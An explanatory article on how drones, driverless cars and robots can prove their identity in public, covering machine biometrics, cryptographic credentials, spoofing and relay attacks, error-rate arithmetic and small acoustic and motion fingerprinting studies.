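# How autonomous machines can prove their identity in public places

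## What does it mean to authenticate a machine in a public place?

To authenticate a machine is to check evidence that it is the machine it appears, or claims, to be. Computers authenticate one another over networks, where they can examine only the messages they receive. In a street or garden, an observer can also see an object, such as a drone, a driverless car or a walking robot, and has to work out whether the messages come from that object. Such encounters are becoming common. According to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), an article on Amazon's own site, the company's drone service was making thousands of deliveries a day in August 2026 and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year.

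### A drone comes for a parcel

Suppose someone has sold a camera and booked a drone courier to collect it. A drone arrives at about the right time and looks like the model in the courier's app. Should the sender load the parcel?

*DroneAudioID* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that recognises drones by their sound, to help stop impostors from collecting parcels. In its scenario, an attacker intercepts the order details, buys a drone of the same model as the courier's and flies it to the pick-up point. The sender mistakes it for the courier's drone and willingly hands over the parcel. The sender can't easily tell the two drones apart by sight, since drones of the same model usually share their size, colour and material.

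The sender's decision depends on which machine this is, who is responsible for it, and whether it has authority to do this here. A drone can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the courier's own drone has come for a neighbour's parcel, the sender may know exactly which machine it is and who runs it, but would still be wrong to load it. A thief may be flying a drone that belonged to the courier last week, so that the serial number is right but the operator (the person or organisation responsible for the machine while it is in use) is wrong. The sender does not need to know which of the courier's two hundred drones has arrived, provided that the courier is responsible for it and sent it for this parcel.

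Much of the early work on drone delivery checked only the customer's identity, which gave the customer no reason to trust the drone. *SyncGait* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Google proposal in which the drone scans a code on the customer's phone, and an Amazon plan to put fingerprint, retina and face scanners on the drone.

### Names, evidence and records

Many digital identity terms "lack a single, consistent definition", according to the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and writing about machines uses them even more loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count a registration number engraved on a drone's shell among its "digital certificates", although anyone with a label printer can reproduce it.

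An identifier is a name or number that refers to one machine, but it proves nothing by itself. A credential is evidence offered to support a claimed identity, such as a signed message that only the right machine could have produced. A trait is a measurable physical or behavioural characteristic of the machine, such as the noise of its motors. A fingerprint is the stored or measured pattern of a trait.

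A checker needs something to compare a machine's credential or trait with, so somebody must first record the machine's key or measure its trait. This step is called enrolment. Tampere University's *Physical-Layer Identification (Advanced)*, a teaching text on recognising devices by their radio signals, describes the usual sequence: capture signals from a known device, extract the features that matter, store them, and later put a new signal through the same steps. Every later check depends on that first record, so an impostor that gets itself enrolled as courier drone 12 will continue to be accepted as that drone.

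Later authentication is either verification or identification. Verification compares the machine with a single record to check whether it is the one it claims to be. Identification compares it with many records to determine which enrolled machine it is. An identification system should also be able to report that the machine matches none of them, and an open-set test measures this by including machines that were never enrolled. The sender in the example needs only verification, because the app has already shown which drone to expect.

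This difference affects the chance of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different machines that a system wrongly accepts as the same. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a machine with its own record that the system wrongly rejects. At the pick-up point, the sender loses a camera to the wrong drone after a false match and turns away the right drone after a false non-match. If the false match rate is 0.1%, an impostor checked against one record has one chance in a thousand of passing. If the system instead compares the impostor with 1,000 records and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. A method good enough for the sender may therefore be far too unreliable for someone who sees an unknown drone and wants to know whose it is.

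### Who is checking

The customer is in the best position to authenticate the machine, because they have an order, an expected delivery time, an app linked to the courier, and a phone with a microphone, a camera and a radio. The main difficulty is distance. Ling and colleagues point out that a drone risks being shot down if it comes close before either side has confirmed the other's identity, and that many existing methods work only at about three to five metres.

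A bystander can see and hear a machine but has no order to check it against. In November 2026 a resident of Spring, Texas, complained of about a dozen delivery drones a day over her home, and the Houston news site Chron identified them as Amazon's. DroneXL's *Amazon Blamed for Drone Noise in Spring. Walmart's Wing Flies There* (2026) questions this because Amazon's one listed Houston site is about 30 miles away and its drones deliver within 7.5 miles, whereas Wing, which carries Walmart's orders, flies from a store about 5 miles away. These distances favour Wing, but a federal environmental decision also covers an Amazon hub roughly 6.7 miles away, which Amazon has not announced as open. The argument over whose drones they were relied on the locations of launch sites because nobody had a reading from the aircraft themselves.

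Sometimes bystanders need to stop a machine more urgently than they need to know whose it is. When a driverless Waymo car entered a Denver farmers' market on September 20, 2026, nobody there knew how to stop it, according to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026). Proof that the car was Waymo's would not have helped much without a way to reach someone who could stop it.

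A police officer can do more than a bystander, at least with a machine on the ground. The officer can stop it, read its plates and serial number, and look these up if there is a registry (an authoritative record linking identifiers to makers, owners and operators). The officer mostly wants to know who is responsible. If a drone is in flight and not broadcasting, the officer sees about as much as a bystander does.

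Roadside sensors record many machines for a few seconds each, usually with no advance information about which ones will pass, so they have to perform the hard form of identification. In *Machine Biometrics*, Sidiropoulos and Papakostas (2021) propose for this setting that a city's sensor networks should take the measurements it uses to recognise cars and robots.

The checker may also be another machine. *Turning Noises to Fingerprint-Free "Credentials"* (Wu and Zeng, 2023) presents a method that a smart doorbell, a delivery dock or a warehouse robot could run with a microphone and a radio link, with no person present. Such a checker can exchange coded messages far faster than a person can, but it has only the sensors its maker fitted and will miss oddities that a person would notice.

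### Measuring the machine or testing a key

One way to prove a machine's identity is to measure the machine. Small manufacturing variations make each motor, propeller and radio circuit slightly different from the next, so a checker can compare a new measurement with the one recorded at enrolment. Sidiropoulos and Papakostas called this "machine biometrics" and defined a machine biometric as a set of measurements of a machine's inherent characteristics. They adopted seven criteria for a usable trait from human biometrics, including uniqueness and permanence. The term "biometrics" is an analogy here, since the field's standard vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022) covers only the recognition of human beings. Sidiropoulos and Papakostas also allow a biometric to identify either a particular machine or a type of machine. This is a large gap in the parcel case, because the attacker has deliberately brought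 a machine of the right type.

Measurement is attractive because it can work without the machine's cooperation. A hovering drone always makes noise, for example, and a microphone can pick it up without the courier's permission.

The other route is to test whether the machine holds a secret. In a digital signature scheme, the machine has two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves it and a public key that anyone may have. The machine uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a body the checker already trusts, that the key belongs to, say, drone 12 of a certain courier. Certificates are public documents, so displaying one proves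 no more than displaying a serial number does. To prove its identity, the machine must sign something new on request, which only the holder of the private key can do.

Zhang and colleagues call certificates of this kind a "virtual license plate", and warn that attackers have broken into issuing bodies and produced fraudulent ones. A valid certificate can also carry too much authority. Each of Shark's connected robot vacuums used a certificate to connect to a cloud service. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) recounts how a researcher found that one vacuum's certificate could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. SharkNinja has since fixed this. The service could identify which vacuum a certificate belonged to, but the limits on what that vacuum could do were far too broad. Proof of identity does not establish what a machine should be allowed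 to do, which is the third of the sender's questions.

### Ways to deceive a checker

Spoofing means producing false signals or measurements that a checking system accepts as real. The aim is often impersonation, where one machine passes as another specific machine or as a member of an authorised fleet. The main deceptions differ in how much of what the system receives is genuine.

| Deception | What the attacker does | Example |
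|---|---|---|
| Copied identifier | Displays or broadcasts a real machine's number | The false drone wears a registration number photographed on a real courier drone. |
| Replay | Records a genuine signal and presents it again later | The false drone carries a loudspeaker playing the recorded hum of a courier drone. |
| Relay attack | Passes live messages between the checker and a distant genuine machine | The false drone forwards the phone's challenge to the real drone, several streets away, and returns the real answer. |
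| Sybil attack | Presents many invented identities at once | One transmitter in a parked car announces thirty drones over a park where none is flying. |
| Imitated trait | Shapes a signal or a machine until its measurements match | The attacker tunes a radio until it shows the same quirks as the courier drone's. |
| Hostile control | Takes command of the genuine machine | An intruder in the courier's software sends the real drone to collect the parcel and land elsewhere. |

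A digital signature alone does not stop replay. NIST defines signatures as protecting authenticity and integrity, and expressly excludes replay protection. A message saying "this is drone 12" that was signed on Monday still has a valid signature on Tuesday, so an impostor could resend it. To prevent this, the checker usually sends a new random number each time and requires a signature on it. A hovering drone can't change its motor sound to answer such a challenge, so systems that identify drones by sound have to detect the recording itself. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack by playing one drone's sound through a Bluetooth speaker while another drone of the same model hovered. They reported 98.5% accuracy, partly because the impostor's own motors remained audible. They used only one model of speaker, and an attacker could try others.

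Researchers at Tampere University distinguish replaying a whole captured signal from imitation, which means constructing a signal that reproduces only the features the system examines. Imitation is subtler than replay because the forgery need not be a good copy. It might look nothing like the original when measured with a different instrument.

A relay attack can succeed even when the check uses a new challenge. Wu and Zeng give the example of a family picnicking in Central Park who order an expensive bottle of wine. Because of a navigation error or faked satellite signals, the real drone hovers near an attacker, while the attacker's drone hovers in front of the family. When the family's phone starts the check, the false drone passes the radio traffic to the attacker's device, which passes it to the real drone. Every message is authentic and current, and nobody has broken any encryption.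 The real drone registers its customer as nearby and releases the wine to the attacker. In the parcel case, the sender's phone receives a correct answer from the courier's drone, but the sender loads the parcel onto the attacker's drone. Both checks lack binding, the established link between a credential and the physical machine in view. Wu and Zeng therefore hold that a drone with its own digital certificate can still be impersonated.

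Hostile control differs from the other cases because the identity check correctly identifies the machine. The check establishes whether a machine holds the enrolled key or shows the enrolled trait, and a hijacked courier drone still does both. It uses its private key to sign whatever the controlling software submits, and its motors sound the same as before. A more accurate check would give more certainty that the drone is the courier's, but it would not reveal the hijacking.

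There is good evidence that such takeovers are possible. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, and found a way to gain full control of one from Bluetooth range without a password. Unitree has since issued new firmware that reportedly blocks the attack. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier flaw, disclosed in September 2025, that affected two of the company's humanoids and two of its four-legged robots. The official record of one of the newer flaws, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function, which means the robot did not check who was giving it instructions. Even a G1 that could prove its identity perfectly to passers-by could have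 been under a stranger's control.

Unitree is not unusual. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses, launched in December 2026, in which 167 of 255 robot-specific weaknesses can be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user. These are known weaknesses, not recorded attacks, and many of the machines will never be used in public places.

A suspicious sender could phone the courier, who may know that the drone is missing or has left its route. This check can fail if the operator doesn't know that someone else has access to the machine. One flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, let a modified app join the real operator's live control session without the operator noticing. If asked, the operator would have mistakenly confirmed that the robot was theirs and under their control.

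## Which properties must a machine's trait have?

Most of a machine's measurable traits don't help distinguish it from other machines. For example, a delivery drone weighs almost the same as others of its model, and its weight changes whenever it picks up a parcel. When Sidiropoulos and Papakostas proposed machine biometrics in 2021, they wanted to define the field "in full proportion to the biometrics of humans", so they adopted the requirements for human biometric traits.

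One definition of machine identity is the set of characteristics that a machine has from its construction or develops during its operation, and that distinguish it from its peers. Under this definition, a courier's drone keeps its identity when the courier sells it, because identity belongs to the hardware, not to the operator. The definition also includes wear. If one of the drone's bearings starts to rattle in March, the rattle becomes part of its identity, even though the courier could not have recorded it when enrolling the drone in January.

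### Seven criteria from human biometrics

The criteria come from *An Introduction to Biometric Recognition* (Jain, Ross and Prabhakar, 2004), which calls uniqueness "distinctiveness" and measurability "collectability". The last column applies the criteria to the motor sound of a delivery drone.

| Criterion | For a human trait | For a machine's trait | For a drone's motor sound |
|---|---|---|---|
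| Universality | Every person has it | Every machine of the type has it | All the drones make a sound, but only with their motors running |
| Uniqueness | Any two people differ enough in it | It distinguishes one machine from another | Drone 12 sounds different from others of its model |
| Permanence | It varies little over time | It remains unchanged over time | Drone 12 sounds the same after months of flying |
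| Measurability | A sensor can measure it quantitatively | A city's sensor networks can acquire it | A microphone picks it up over the traffic |
| Performance | Recognition is accurate and fast enough for the resources it takes | Recognition is accurate and uses sustainable resources | A phone reaches the right answer while the drone hovers |
| Acceptability | People are willing to accept its use | The machine allows measurement without permission | Anyone nearby may record it |
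| Circumvention | Fraud rarely fools the system | An unauthorised machine cannot imitate another | A loudspeaker does not pass for drone 12 |

In the original list, only four of the seven criteria define a suitable trait. The other three, performance, acceptability and circumvention, are issues for a complete recognition system. Sidiropoulos and Papakostas apply all seven to the trait itself, which loses a useful distinction. The same motor sound might support an accurate system in a quiet garden but a very inaccurate one beside a motorway.

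Universality is also harder to achieve than it looks. It makes sense to define it separately for each type of machine, because a walking robot has no propellers. But even within one type, a trait may sometimes be missing, as when a parked drone makes no motor sound. Jain and colleagues count failures to capture or enrol a trait separately from matching errors. They warn that a system that rejects poor samples at enrolment will seem more accurate than it is, because only good records remain in its database.

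Sidiropoulos and Papakostas did not show that any trait meets all the requirements on the list. Their experiment used engine sound to recognise car manufacturers, not individual cars, and they left permanence to future work.

### Where the analogy with people fails

According to *AI Identity* (2026), human identity rests on a living body that persists through sleep, conversation and changes of social role. Biometric checks rely on fingerprints, faces and irises as stable signatures of that body. Machines have nothing as durable, and manufacturers usually try to make each machine identical to the last.

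Identical twins are the closest human parallel to mass-produced machines. As Jain and colleagues point out, they share their DNA but have different fingerprints and irises. Machines of the same model likewise share a design. For example, all drones of one model have the same number of propeller blades, so counting the blades can at best identify the model. To recognise an individual drone, a checker has to rely on chance differences caused by manufacture or wear. Tighter tolerances could reduce the manufacturing differences, but Tampere University notes that the extra cost often makes this impractical for radio circuits.

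*Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) excludes comparisons between identical twins from the false match rate, because twins produce a different distribution of scores. That is reasonable for people, few of whom have an identical twin. But a courier's fleet may contain hundreds of drones of the same model, and the thief in the parcel scenario has deliberately bought another. A false match rate for drones is therefore of little use to the sender unless it was measured between drones of the same model.

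Tests that mix device models can be misleading because a system may be recognising a device's model as well as the individual unit. Han (2026), in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, compared real hardware families of radios with random groupings of the same sizes. The real families produced a stronger signal than all 999 random groupings, both among 134 Wi-Fi radios and among 15 long-range LoRa radios. Han also found differences among 122 radios of a single model, but could not separate them from the conditions of each radio's recording session.

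A trait that comes from a replaceable part can be lost or stolen, unlike human biometric features, which Sidiropoulos and Papakostas write "cannot be stolen, lost or forgotten". The machine loses the trait when a mechanic replaces the part. A thief can steal the trait by moving the radio board from a courier's drone into another drone, which will then transmit with the courier drone's quirks.

A repair can change a machine's trait permanently, whereas an injured body part can heal. Mansfield and Wayman suggest separating enrolment and testing by at least the time the body part takes to heal, which they put at two to three weeks for fingerprints. A drone with a new motor will not gradually return to its old sound, so the operator has to enrol it again, and each new enrolment gives an impostor another chance to get into the records.

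Software can change a trait without anyone touching the hardware. If an update alters how a drone's flight controller varies the motor speeds, every drone that installs it may sound different, and the whole fleet could fail its identity checks at once.

Some owners will change a machine's trait on purpose, as some people do with their own. *Some Research Problems in Biometrics* (Ross, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) shows a surgically altered fingerprint and describes how cosmetic contact lenses can hide the texture of an iris. Fitting different propellers to a drone is much easier than surgery. Radio fingerprints can also be a target, and *HidePrint* (2024) concerns deliberately obscuring them to protect a device's anonymity. The circumvention criterion for machines covers only imitation of another identity, so it doesn't cover an owner who wants a drone to match no record. *CPU-Auth* (2026)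 has a broader requirement, stability, which includes resistance to deliberate attempts to change a fingerprint as well as to the passage of time.

Acceptability changes most when the criteria are adapted from people to machines. Jain and colleagues define it as the extent to which people are willing to accept the use of a trait in their daily lives. In the machine version, a trait is acceptable if the machine enables its measurement "without any permission". But measuring a machine can also affect the people who own it, ride in it or live with it. A sensor network that recognises a car at every junction also tracks its driver, and Tampere University warns that identifying devices by their signals can enable tracking without the user's consent. Under the reworded criterion, a trait does well if the machine's owner cannot refuse the measurement. That helps a city trying to identify a rogue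 drone, but it no longer protects people's interests as the original criterion did.

### Four properties of a radio fingerprint

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication*, propose uniqueness, stability, distinguishability and unforgeability as the properties a radio frequency fingerprint needs. Their framework is conceptual and they ran no experiments, but it clears up an ambiguity in the word "uniqueness".

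A radio fingerprint begins as small distortions that imperfect components add to a transmitted signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call these the intrinsic fingerprint. A checker cannot observe it directly. If the transmitter sends a signal x, the checker gets R(H(x) + n), where H is the effect of the path through the air, n is noise and interference, and R is the effect of the checker's own receiver. The features the checker extracts from this result are the observed fingerprint.

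Uniqueness means that different transmitters have physically different intrinsic fingerprints. The other properties concern the fingerprints that the receiver observes. Stability means that the observed fingerprints of one device stay close together when conditions such as time, location or signal strength change. Distinguishability means that the observed fingerprints of different devices stay apart. Unforgeability means that an attacker cannot repeatedly produce signals that the receiver accepts as another device's.

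Two drones can therefore have different intrinsic fingerprints that a cheap receiver cannot separate. A system can also appear to separate two drones because it has learned the difference between two recording sites. Mansfield and Wayman describe a similar problem in human biometrics. The makers of KING, a collection of voice recordings, had to take their equipment apart about halfway through. They reassembled it according to the original wiring diagram, but its frequency response had changed slightly, and the resulting divide in the data complicated later analysis. The same reasoning applies to motor sound, which reaches the checker through moving air and a particular microphone.

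Specialists disagree about whether a device's hardware imperfections can be assumed to be unique. In their 2025 survey, *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security*, Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues describe these imperfections as "unique and stable". Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that random variation does not guarantee enough variety, and that researchers should estimate how often two devices would have fingerprints that are the same for practical purposes. The second position is safer, because telling apart the devices in one laboratory is weak evidence that the same method would work on the millions outside it.

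For wired connections, Zhang and Hu (2026) calculated in *Physical-Layer Fingerprint-Space Capacity Analysis for 100BASE-TX Devices in IIoT* that a common type of network card could have about 30 billion distinguishable fingerprints within its technical standard. If devices fell evenly across those possibilities, about 200,000 of them would be enough for an even chance that some two shared a fingerprint, for the same reason that a room of 23 people has about an even chance of a shared birthday. Real devices are unlikely to fall evenly, because cards of one model have parts in common, so the first collision would probably come sooner. One such pair somewhere in the world would matter little to a customer checking a single drone, but a registry that relied on fingerprints to name every machine would have to deal with it.

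The framework partly overlaps with the seven criteria. Stability is stricter than permanence, since a trait must stay the same across places and receivers as well as over time, and unforgeability corresponds to circumvention. Yadav, Feraudo and colleagues (2020), in *Position paper*, use an even shorter list for internet-connected devices: a fingerprint should be unique, hard to forge and reproducible when the environment changes. Neither the framework nor this list includes acceptability, so a trait could meet every requirement in both and still be one that nobody should collect in a public street.

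Unforgeability also needs its own test. Mansfield and Wayman base the standard impostor test on "zero-effort" attempts, in which the impostor presents their own trait. The equivalent for drones is an attacker who flies an ordinary drone and hopes its sound will match. An attacker who brings a loudspeaker or a tuned radio may succeed far more often, and the false match rate does not measure that difference.

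### Errors multiply with the number of machines

Two recordings of the same drone are never identical, so a checker calculates a similarity score and accepts the drone if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system more tolerant of wind and worn bearings, which reduces the false non-match rate, but it also lets in more impostors, which increases the false match rate. A developer can change the threshold to improve either rate while making the other worse, so a reader needs both rates, measured at the same threshold.

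Accuracy can vary greatly between biometric traits. In the 2019 results that Ross and colleagues collected, a leading fingerprint system wrongly rejected 0.036% of genuine comparisons at a false match rate of 0.01%, while a leading voice system rejected 39% at the same false match rate. The tests used different data, and both technologies have had years to improve since, but the results show that a biometric is not necessarily accurate.

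False matches become more likely as the number of records grows, as the earlier example with 1,000 records showed. If FMR is the false match rate for one comparison, N is the number of enrolled machines and the comparisons are independent, an unenrolled machine's chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − FMR)<sup>N</sup>

With a false match rate of 0.1% and 10,000 enrolled machines, the chance of at least one false match is above 99.99% if the comparisons are independent. The expected number of false matches is the number of enrolled machines times the false match rate, or ten. This average holds even if the comparisons are not independent, but the false matches may then be unevenly spread. One stranger's drone might match forty records because it sounds like a popular model, while a drone with an unusual sound might match none.

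Jain and colleagues consider a much better system, which uses fingerprints and has 10,000 users and a false match rate of 0.001%. The formula still gives an impostor a nearly 10% chance of a false match on each attempt. An impostor who tried all ten fingers would have about a 63% chance of at least one false match, under the same assumption of independence. Keeping the risk below 1% for a single attempt with 10,000 records requires a false match rate of about one in a million.

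A system can reduce false matches by searching fewer records. If flight plans show that only 20 of the 10,000 drones could be in the area, a false match rate of 0.1% gives an unknown drone about a 2% chance of matching one of them. But if the shortlist omits the right drone, perhaps because it has strayed off course, even a perfect measurement cannot identify it.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose that a courier's app checks 10,000 arriving drones, of which one is an impostor. The app has a false non-match rate of 2% and catches 99% of impostors. It will wrongly reject about 200 of the 9,999 genuine drones, and on average it will catch 0.99 impostors. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

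0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 199.98) ≈ 0.5%

Only about one alarm in 200 involves an impostor, although the app catches nearly every impostor it checks. The figure is low because impostors are rare. If one drone in 100 were an impostor, about a third of the app's alarms would be real. If impostors stayed at one in 10,000 but the false non-match rate fell to 0.1%, about 9% of alarms would be real.

Jain and colleagues give a similar example of an airport that searches for 100 wanted criminals. The airport's system raises an alarm when a passenger matches a wanted person, whereas a check at a delivery raises one when there is no match. With a false match rate of 0.001% per comparison and 200,000 passengers a day, the airport would have about 200 false alarms daily, even with a 99% chance of recognising a criminal who walked in.

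The courier's check is still useful. A drone has a one-in-10,000 chance of being an impostor before the check and about a one-in-a-million chance after passing it. The difficulty is deciding what to do when a drone fails. Senders who have seen only false alarms will learn to load the parcel anyway, and sending a security guard to each alarm would mean about 200 wasted trips for every thief.

A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If another method had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about one in five drones that failed both checks would be an impostor. Repeating the same measurement might help much less. Wu and Zeng traced the rare failures of their sound-based method to gusts of wind, and a recording made ten seconds later could easily catch the same gust.

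### A test needs many machines

These calculations depend on measured error rates. Suppose a laboratory borrows eight drones of one model and compares every drone with every other, which gives 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. If the system tells the two drones apart in every pair, the observed false match rate is zero, but a test this small cannot show that the true rate is close to zero.

If a system's true false match rate is p, the chance of seeing no false match in N independent comparisons is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Under the Rule of 3, an approximation that Mansfield and Wayman describe, N comparisons without an error give 95% confidence only that the true rate is no more than about 3/N. For 28 comparisons, that limit is roughly 10%. A system that wrongly matched one pair of drones in ten would still pass the laboratory's test about one time in twenty.

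Even this limit is too optimistic, because the pairs overlap. Each drone appears in seven of them, so one drone with an unusual rattle makes seven comparisons easy. If the pairs had to be strictly independent, each drone could appear only once. That would leave four pairs, and four successes are compatible with a false match rate as high as 53%. Mansfield and Wayman still recommend using all the pairs, since the overlapping comparisons add some information. The upper limit on the false match rate for eight drones therefore lies somewhere between 10% and 53%.

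Making more recordings of the same drones does not solve the problem. With 100 recordings of each of the eight drones, the laboratory could make 280,000 comparisons between different drones. If none produced a false match, a careless use of the Rule of 3 would give a false match rate of about 0.001%, even though the laboratory would still know almost nothing about any other drone. Wu and Zeng wrongly accepted 0.6% of 1,000 comparisons in their test of same-model impostors, but all 1,000 came from two drones. Their method compares simultaneous recordings and needs no stored fingerprint, so it depends less on each drone having a unique sound. Even so, two drones are a small sample of those an attacker might buy.

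Standard statistical formulas can make such results look firmer than they are. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied tests in which errors are rare and the same items recur in many comparisons. In one simulation they gave two face-matching algorithms the same error rate, yet several common methods produced confidence intervals that made one algorithm look worse. Another common approach, drawing repeated samples from the existing data, cannot show the uncertainty in a test with no errors, because every new sample will also contain none. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula that works for error rates near zero, adjusted for the overlap between comparisons.

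Under the Rule of 3, supporting a false match rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent comparisons without an error. Seventy-eight drones would supply that many pairs if each drone could be reused across pairs, but fully independent pairs would require 6,000 drones. A search of 10,000 records might need a rate of one in a million, which would take about 2,450 drones even with reuse. Measuring a rate takes more comparisons than setting an upper limit on it. The Rule of 30 requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one, which at a rate of 0.1% means around 30,000 independent comparisons. Both rules appear in the international standard for biometric testing, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1:2006* (2006). Human biometrics can meet such demands, as one iris evaluation listed by Ross and colleagues covered 260,809 people.

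Even a large test may leave out unenrolled machines. In a closed-set test, every machine is already enrolled, and the system only has to choose among them. According to Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, this is probably the most studied case in radio fingerprinting. A system that scores 100% on eight enrolled drones in such a test can only identify a ninth drone as one of those eight. The thief's drone would not be enrolled, so the sender needs results from an open-set test, which includes unenrolled drones, preferably of the same model as the courier's.

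## Can a machine be recognised by its sound or movement?

In small tests, researchers have told drones of the same model apart by their sound with more than 99% accuracy, and have recognised cars by how they pitch over bumps with more than 90% accuracy. But these tests involved a few dozen machines at most, and the training and test data usually came from the same recording sessions. Results are weaker for drones that have not been enrolled, and fitting new propellers can make an enrolled drone unrecognisable.

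### How small defects become measurable

Drones commonly use brushless motors, in which fixed coils of wire create a rotating magnetic field that turns a set of magnets (the rotor). If the rotor is slightly off-centre, the air gap around it is uneven, so the magnetic force varies as the rotor turns and the motor's body vibrates. A loose, unbalanced or misaligned rotor adds further vibration. In *SoundUAV*, Ramesh, Pathier and Han (2019) used both effects to recognise motors. They examined the motors behind some of their system's mistakes and found two with badly placed rotors.

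Propellers add a louder sound. Its lowest strong tone is the blade-passing frequency, which equals the number of blades times the revolutions per minute, divided by 60 (Shulman, 2026, *EchoHawk*). A two-bladed propeller turning 9,600 times a minute produces a tone at 320 Hz, with weaker tones (harmonics) at 640 Hz, 960 Hz and so on. Zhang and colleagues recorded two DJI Mini 2 drones and found a fundamental tone near 320 Hz in both, as expected from identical motors and batteries. The drones differed mainly in the strength and exact frequency of their higher harmonics.

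A car's tyres, springs and dampers determine how its body moves after the wheels hit a bump. These parts vary between models and, to a lesser extent, between cars of the same model. A motion sensor inside the car can record the resulting differences in movement.

### From a recording to a decision

Zhang and colleagues' system, DroneAudioID, shows how a recording becomes an answer. The customer holds up a phone for at least half a second while the drone hovers. The system then works through these steps:

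1. It scales the recording to a standard peak level, so that holding the phone closer makes less difference.
2. It cuts the recording into frames of a tenth of a second, each overlapping the next by half, and filters out weak high-frequency noise.
3. It converts each frame into a spectrum, which gives the energy at each frequency. It ignores everything above 8 kHz, because about 95% of a drone's sound energy lies below that.
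4. It adds up the energy within 40 frequency bands.
5. It compresses the pattern across those bands into 40 coefficients and adds the frame's total energy, which makes 41 numbers per frame.
6. A classifier, in this case a neural network trained on labelled recordings of the enrolled drones, estimates the probability that the sound came from each of them. The system averages its estimates over five consecutive windows.
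7. If no probability exceeds a set threshold, the system reports an unknown drone. Otherwise it names the most probable one.

The choice of bands in the fourth step strongly affects accuracy. Speech recognition software usually has narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies, to imitate human hearing. Zhang and colleagues instead spaced their bands evenly up to about 2 kHz, the range in which their drones' harmonics differed most, and accuracy rose from 93.8% to 99.6%.

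### An engine test that recognised car makers

Sidiropoulos and Papakostas tested machine biometrics on 122 recordings of car engines from five manufacturers: Citroën, Fiat, Ford, Opel and Peugeot. They left each car in neutral, opened the bonnet and placed a microphone at the centre of the engine. They recorded for 15 seconds each at 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 revolutions per minute.

They then cut the recordings into short segments and calculated 22 features for each, including loudness and the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by energy. They used these features to test how well nine kinds of classifier could identify the manufacturer. The best, a small neural network, was right for 98.5% of segments at 2,000 revolutions per minute. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a segment according to the most similar stored segments, scored 98.2%. Three simpler linear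 classifiers scored 72% to 75%.

These scores are hard to interpret because of how the test worked. Sidiropoulos and Papakostas tested each segment after training the classifier on all the others. The dataset with the shortest segments had 1,277 of them, from roughly 40 recordings at most, so the training data typically included about 30 other segments from the same 15 seconds of sound as the test segment. A classifier could label the test segment by matching it to these segments, which shared its car, microphone position and background noise. This would explain the high nearest-neighbour score, although the score doesn't prove that it happened. A fairer test would have excluded every recording of the tested car from the training data.

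Shulman measured how much this kind of overlap can inflate a system's results. In a public collection of drone sounds, 1,332 files came from only 257 continuous recordings. When Shulman put all the files from each recording in either the training set or the test set, one classifier's detection rate fell from 93.7% to 87.5% at a false alarm rate of 5%, so it missed about twice as many drones. That classifier only had to detect a drone, so the effect on the engine test could be larger or smaller.

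The size of the engine test is also unclear. The text mentions 19 car models, but the table lists only 11. The table's counts add up to 33 cars, which would make 99 recordings at three per car, not the reported 122. Some cars may be missing from the table, or the researchers may have recorded some more often than others, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Even a flawless version of this test would have shown only that a classifier can recognise a car's maker, not that it can tell a courier's Fiat Panda from a thief's. A roadside microphone would also pick up the engine through a closed bonnet, along with tyres, wind and other traffic. Sidiropoulos and Papakostas left permanence to future work, so nobody knows whether their classifier would have recognised the same engines a month later.

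Most of the method would not work on electric cars, including Waymo's driverless taxis. An electric car has no engine to idle, so it makes very little noise in neutral. Its motor whines when it moves, and Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that individual electric motors can sound different. However, they tested small drone motors in the open. Many electric cars also play an artificial warning sound at low speed. That sound would make a poor fingerprint, because every car of a model can play the same file and an impostor can copy it.

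### Recognising a car by its ride

A car's response to the road doesn't depend on whether it has an engine. In *Continuous Authentication of Automotive Vehicles Using Inertial Measurement Units*, Baldini, Geib and Giuliani (2019) taped a motion sensor to the dashboard of each of 12 cars. They included six Fiat Pandas of the same version to make the cars harder to tell apart. The same driver took every car around a two-kilometre circuit at least 20 times.

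Traffic made the speed vary from lap to lap, so the researchers divided each lap at its bends and stretched or squeezed the data for each section to a common length. The most useful measurement was pitch, the rotation that raises or lowers the car's nose. They converted it into a spectrum and kept only the energy in six frequency bands. A classifier using these six numbers identified the right car more than 90% of the time, and more than 95% on some stretches of road. It was less accurate where the road was smooth, which suggests it would also be less accurate on a motorway.

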